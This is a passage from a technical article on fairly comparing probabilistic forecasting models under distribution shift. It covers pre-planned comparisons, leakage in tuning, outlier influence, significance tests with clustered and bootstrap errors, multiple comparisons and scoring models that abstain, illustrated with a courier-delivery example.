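1. Write down the splits, scores, subgroups and rules for unanswered cases before fitting anything. With four scores and three shifted sets there are 12 ways to compare two models, and an evaluator who chooses afterwards can often find one that favours the preferred model.
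2. Tune every model on source data, meaning data drawn like the training data. Otherwise the shifted score partly measures how well someone fitted the test set.
3. Score the in-distribution and shifted sets separately, because a pooled average can hide a model that is wide everywhere.
4. Subtract the two models' scores case by case. Comparing two averages with separate error bars mixes the difference between the models with the difference between easy and hard cases.
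5. Inspect the cases that contribute most to the difference. Without this step, one typing error can choose the model.
6. Report every planned comparison, including the unflattering ones, so that readers can judge how many chances a model had to win.
7. Decide using the costs of the intended use. The model with the best average score may be the wrong one for a firm that cares mainly about late deliveries.

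### Tuning without the shifted labels

Tuning on source data is necessary, but it may not help under a severe shift. In each run, Lawal and colleagues held back a fifth of the training rows and fitted several candidate settings on the rest (eight for most methods). They generally kept the candidate with the best interval score on the held-back rows, then checked whether improvements over the default settings also appeared on the test sets.

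| Test set | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Runs in which tuning beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under the hard shift, tuning made little difference on average but a large difference in some cases. Choosing the kernel on source data made the conformal Gaussian process's interval score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the heating data. The source data contain no cases from the new region, so we can't tell from them which kernel is right for that region. Lawal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several kernels or architectures when a model has to extrapolate.

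Fitting a width factor to the shifted labels instead is leakage, because the fit uses the size of the model's errors on the shifted data, which the test is meant to measure. The narrow model would then tie with the adaptive one, as it would with a temperature fitted to the shifted set.

Choosing among finished models by their scores on shifted data leaks less information, but it still overstates the winner's performance. If eight settings are equally good and their measured NLLs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the eight will look about 0.14 better than it is.

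If a firm will have some labels from the new district before it relies on the model, it can legitimately use them. It should split the labelled deliveries by whole days, fit the width factor on one part, score the other part, and give every competing model the same labels. The result then describes performance after local recalibration, not robustness to an unseen district.

Leakage can also occur within the source data. Conformal methods set their interval widths on held-out calibration cases, and Lawal and colleagues tested two ways of choosing those cases for the jet engines. When they drew individual readings instead of whole engines, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points and the intervals became 10% to 30% narrower. The model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its calibration errors were too small.

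### How one point can decide a ranking

Suppose a shifted test set has 1,000 points. Two models make the same mean predictions, but the narrow one always states $s = 1$ and the wide one $s = 2$. On 999 points the residuals have a mean square of 1, and on the last point the residual is 50. The wide model's NLL minus the narrow model's is

$$d_i = \ln 2 - \tfrac38 r_i^2.$$

The difference in log-likelihood, narrow minus wide, averages +0.32 over the 999 ordinary points, so the narrow model is better there. The last point contributes −936.8, which brings the average over all 1,000 points to −0.62 and puts the wide model ahead. A residual of just over 29 would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

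If a clerk mistyped the outcome at that point, the wide model's lead is meaningless. But if the outcome was real, the narrow model assigned almost no probability to an event that can happen, and the evaluator has learned something important from a single case. To find out which, the evaluator should sort the cases by the absolute value of $d_i$, which puts the most influential cases first, whichever model they favor, and check the original records of the top few.

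The report should then give other figures alongside the mean. If the 999 ordinary residuals are normal, the median difference is +0.52 and the narrow model scores better on about 83% of points. Leaving out the most influential point changes the mean difference from −0.62 to +0.32. These figures let readers see that the ranking depends on one case. If the data come in groups, such as days, the evaluator should also leave out one whole group at a time.

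None of these figures should replace the mean, because they don't share its propriety. Suppose the outcomes are standard normal. The median NLL of a forecast with the right mean is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) + \ln s + \frac{0.455}{2s^2},$$

since half of all squared outcomes are below 0.455. This is lowest at $s = 0.67$, and 95% intervals with that spread contain only 81% of outcomes. An evaluator who ranked models by their median NLL would therefore select overconfident ones.

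The CRPS is better at limiting the influence of an outlier. At the point with a residual of 50, doubling $s$ lowers the CRPS by only 0.56, which offsets the increases on about six ordinary points. The narrow model's mean CRPS over the 1,000 points is still lower by 0.09.

### Testing whether a lead is real

The usual test for a difference in average score is the Diebold-Mariano test. As *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) describes it for log scores, the statistic is the difference between the two average scores divided by its estimated standard error:

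$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of the paired differences and $\hat\sigma$ is their estimated standard deviation. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a value of $t$ beyond ±1.96 is significant. In the example with 1,000 points, $t$ is −0.66, so the wide model's lead is not significant, which seems right because the lead depends on one case.

But the test can be badly wrong if the test set contains no outliers. Suppose residuals of 50 occur once in 1,000 cases on average, so that the wide model really is better by 0.62. About 37% of test sets of this size contain no such case. In those test sets $t$ is around +19, and the evaluator would conclude with great confidence that the narrow model is better. The result significantly favors the wide model only if the test set contains at least five outliers, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

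*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) analyses the same problem for the interval score. If an outcome falls inside both models' intervals, the difference between their scores is the difference between the intervals' widths, which the evaluator knew beforehand. Only misses, where the outcome falls outside at least one interval, add new information, so the number of misses is the effective sample size. When there are few misses, nearly every case slightly favours the narrower interval, the estimated standard error is small, and the test tends to pick the model with narrower intervals.

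Coelho simulated pairs of 99% interval forecasts with equal expected scores, using 250 cases in each comparison. The test should have significantly favoured the narrower forecast in 2.5% of comparisons. It did so in 12.0% with normal outcomes and 18.6% with heavy-tailed ones. The error rate was more than twice the intended rate in every setting with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed settings with more.

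In evaluations under shift, having too few misses is mainly a problem on in-distribution sets and in small subgroups. A model with 60% coverage on a shifted set of 250 cases has 100 misses, which is plenty. But a calibrated model's 95% intervals have no misses in 46% of subgroups of 15 cases. Coelho recommends reporting the number of cases in which at least one interval missed.

One remedy, the bootstrap-t, worked fairly well in Coelho's simulations. It replaces the fixed limits of ±1.96 with limits estimated by resampling the data, which allows for the lopsided distribution of the differences. It kept the rate of false results favoring the narrower forecast at or below 3.6%, except in one setting with about four expected misses, where it was 6.4%. However, resampling can't supply outliers that the test set doesn't contain. Coelho proves that when very few misses are expected, any test that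 properly controls its errors has almost no power, so the evaluator needs more data.

Coelho also compared forecasts of large daily losses on seven stock indices, in windows of 250 days. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of the significant results that favoured the more cautious model. With a bootstrap-t that resampled blocks of consecutive days, these figures were 12.9% and 9.5%.

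**Cases that belong together.** Because deliveries on the same day are related, 1,000 deliveries from 50 days contain less information than 1,000 from separate days. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about testing language models, gives a standard error that allows for this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(d_{i,c} - \bar d)(d_{j,c} - \bar d)}.$$

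The formula here uses paired differences instead of single scores. The sum runs over pairs of cases in the same cluster $c$, such as a day, and it is large when differences within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean. With 20 deliveries a day and a correlation of 0.2 between the differences for deliveries on the same day, the standard error is about 2.2 times the usual one. The adjustment reached a factor of 3 in the paper's examples.

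*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) handles clusters by resampling whole documents, each with all its search queries. An ordinary bootstrap would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of about three. The courier firm can combine cluster resampling with the bootstrap-t.

1. Compute $d_i$ for every delivery, then $\bar d$ and its clustered standard error. Their ratio is $t$.
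2. Draw days at random with replacement until the resample has as many days as the test set, and include every delivery from each drawn day.
3. In the resample, compute the mean $\bar d^*$, its clustered standard error, and $t^* = (\bar d^* - \bar d)/\text{SE}^*$.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The lead is significant at the 5% level if $t$ lies outside the middle 95% of the $t^*$ values.

The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the differences have a finite variance, which may not hold when their tails are very heavy. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows that when the variance is infinite, a test at the 5% level can reject a true hypothesis of equal performance up to 70% of the time, and more data don't help.

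The NLL is especially prone to this problem because its differences grow with the square of the residual. If residuals follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, their variance is finite but their squares have infinite variance, and so do the differences in NLL between two normal forecasts with different fixed spreads. The CRPS avoids this problem for a fixed pair of forecasts because the difference between their scores stays bounded however extreme the outcome is. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests on 100 heavy-tailed outcomes, and the test based on the CRPS identified the better of two imperfect forecasts more often than the one based on the log score.

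Frederiksen and colleagues address this with subsampling. They recompute the statistic on many smaller portions of the data and take the critical values from the results, which works whether or not the variance is finite. In their comparison of risk forecasts for emerging-market currencies, the standard test suggested that one sophisticated model beat all nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer conclude that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were worse than any of the sophisticated ones.

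**Many comparisons.** Twelve methods make 66 pairs, and testing each pair on two test sets with two scores takes 264 tests. If all the methods were equally good, about 13 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison run, including those an author might prefer not to report. One of the corrections it offers is Holm's method, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

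### Averaging over several datasets

Changing units adds the same constant to every model's NLL, so the differences between models stay the same but percentage improvements change. If two models have NLLs of 2.0 and 1.8 in minutes, the second looks 10% better. In seconds, the NLLs are 6.09 and 5.89, and the second looks only 3% better. Reports should therefore give differences in NLL for each dataset.

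The CRPS has the units of the outcome, so tasks whose outcomes are on a larger scale count for more when scores are averaged across tasks. Buchweitz and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters who are each better at one of two tasks. Suppose the courier firm forecasts van trips, whose true standard deviation is 2 minutes, and lorry trips, whose true standard deviation is 20 minutes. Model P predicts the right spread for vans and double the right spread for lorries, while model Q does the reverse. The table shows how much each model's score exceeds that of the true distribution, averaged over the two tasks.

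| Score | P, right on vans | Q, right on lorries | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.16 | 0.16 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.92 | 0.09 | Q |
| Quadratic score | 0.0017 | 0.0166 | P |

The two models make the same relative error, and the choice of score alone determines the winner. If lateness costs the firm the same per minute in either vehicle, the extra weight that the CRPS gives lorry trips is appropriate. If the datasets have unrelated units, such as megawatts and megapascals, the weighting is arbitrary, and the evaluator can divide each dataset's CRPS by a fixed scale, such as the standard deviation of its training outcomes. Lawal and colleagues divided by the range of outcomes in the whole dataset. This is fine for a retrospective comparison, but that range would be unknown at deployment.

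Averaging differences in NLL avoids the problem of units, but one dataset on which a method does very badly can still dominate the average, as the naval data did in the gap splits. Recomputing the average with each dataset left out in turn will show whether this has happened. Averaging ranks instead limits the influence of any one dataset, but it ignores how large the differences between methods are.

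Most of Lawal and colleagues' significance tests used 35 pairs of results, from five random seeds on each of seven datasets. They caution that these tests show only whether a drop in coverage is consistent on those seven datasets. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new datasets has seven cases rather than 35, because repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't add datasets.

### Models that decline to answer

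Some methods can decline to make a prediction, which may be the right response to an unfamiliar input but complicates scoring. Weighted conformalised quantile regression, which Lawal and colleagues left out of their main comparison, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the test case. It also gives the test case a weight, to allow for the chance that its error is larger than any seen so far. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval can reach the required 95% coverage, so the method returns an infinite one.

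Under the hard shift, the method returned infinite intervals for 85% of points on average, and for 98% on the five extrapolation datasets. Lawal and colleagues consider this an appropriate response to extrapolation, since the calibration data contain no information about errors there. But the method's finite intervals weren't always reliable. On the concrete data, it returned finite intervals for about eight points per run, and they contained the true value for only 67% of those points.

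An infinite interval always contains the outcome, so counting it as covered would reward a useless prediction. It would also make the average interval score infinite. But excluding points with infinite intervals biases the comparison against the other models, because those points are usually the hardest. On six datasets under the soft shift, the weighted method covered 95% of the points where its interval was finite, while the ordinary version, whose intervals are always finite, covered 91%. The weighted method gave infinite intervals for 26% of the points, so some of its higher coverage may come from excluding difficult cases.

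Buchweitz and colleagues consider two forecasters who make identical forecasts, except that one skips a large-scale task. They conclude that the CRPS favours the one who skips it, the log score is neutral and the quadratic score favours the one who answers. Their conclusion holds for the excess over the true distribution's score, but an evaluator sees only the raw scores. Suppose both forecasters state the true distribution for van trips, and one also does so for lorry trips. The one who skips the lorries has an NLL of 2.11, and the other averages 3.26. The raw CRPS and quadratic score also favour the one who skips the lorries in this example.

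There are three reasonable ways to compare such a method with the others.

- **Score every model on the cases that all of them answered.** This is fair for those cases, and the score stays proper as long as each method decides whether to answer before the outcome is known. But the subset may be tiny, and the most cautious method determines what it contains. The report should state its size and also score the remaining models on the cases left out.
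- **Replace each missing answer with a fallback forecast.** The fallback should be what a user would really get, such as a dispatcher's estimate or an interval based on all past deliveries. The evaluator can then score every model on every case.
- **Charge a stated cost for each unanswered case.** If a method leaves a share $q$ unanswered, scores $S$ on the rest and pays $a$ for each refusal, its total is $(1-q)S + qa$. Suppose it answers 15% of deliveries with an average interval score of 12 minutes, and a rival answers all of them with an average of 30. The totals are equal at $a = 33$ minutes, so the firm should prefer the cautious method only if a refusal costs it less than that.

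The fallback is usually the best choice when the evaluator knows how people will use the model. When the right penalty for a refusal is uncertain, reporting the break-even value of $a$ lets readers compare it with their own penalty.

### The table to report

The table below does this for the four models from the earlier example. To include a worst subgroup, we split the shifted set into two equal-sized bands, one near the training data and one far from it. The mean squared errors in the near and far bands are 4 and 28 for the first three models, and 1 and 7 for the better-mean model, so the overall averages are the same as in the earlier example. The errors in each band are normal with mean zero. Cells with two values give the in-distribution result first.

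| Measure | Narrow | Wide | Adaptive | Better-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.42 / 8.92 | 2.34 / 2.81 | 1.42 / 2.81 | 1.42 / 2.92 |
| CRPS | 0.56 / 2.48 | 1.03 / 2.17 | 0.56 / 2.17 | 0.56 / 1.13 |
| Mean squared error | 1 / 16 | 1 / 16 | 1 / 16 | 1 / 4 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% / 48% | >99.9% / 93% | 95% / 93% | 95% / 75% |
| Mean interval width | 3.9 / 3.9 | 15.7 / 15.7 | 3.9 / 15.7 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
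| Worst-subgroup coverage, shifted | 29% | 86% | 86% | 54% |
| Shifted NLL after in-distribution rescaling | 8.92 | 8.92 | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| Shifted NLL with constant width | 8.92 | 8.92 | 8.92 | 2.92 |

The last two rows are the baselines described earlier, which remove the benefit of uniform widening. A real report should also give the number of cases and clusters, an interval for each paired difference, the result without the most influential case or cluster, and the share of cases on which each model abstained.

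Different patterns in these results support different conclusions.

| Pattern | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| A lead in shifted NLL survives rescaling, and the model beats its constant-width baseline | Its widths contain useful information about the shift |
| A lead in shifted NLL disappears after rescaling, and in-distribution NLL is worse | The lead came from being wide everywhere |
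| Squared error is lower but coverage is poor | The means are better and the intervals are too narrow |
| NLL and CRPS favour different models | The ranking depends on how much width or large misses should cost |
| Overall coverage is good but one subgroup's is poor | The intervals aren't reliable for that subgroup |
| The lead reverses without one case or cluster | The ranking is unsettled until someone checks the records or collects more data |
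| No model beats a fixed forecast that ignores the inputs | None of the models is useful for this shift |

In this example, the firm can rule out the wide model because the adaptive model matches it on every shifted measure and is much sharper on familiar deliveries. Choosing between the adaptive and better-mean models is harder. The adaptive model has a slightly better shifted NLL (2.81 against 2.92), but the better-mean model has a much better CRPS (1.13 against 2.17).

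If customers plan around the quoted intervals, the adaptive model is the safer choice, because its intervals cover 86% of outcomes even in the far band, compared with 54% for the better-mean model. If the firm uses only the predicted times to plan routes, it should use the better-mean model. The firm could also collect labelled deliveries from the new district, use some of them to widen the better-mean model's intervals there, and test the new intervals on the rest.
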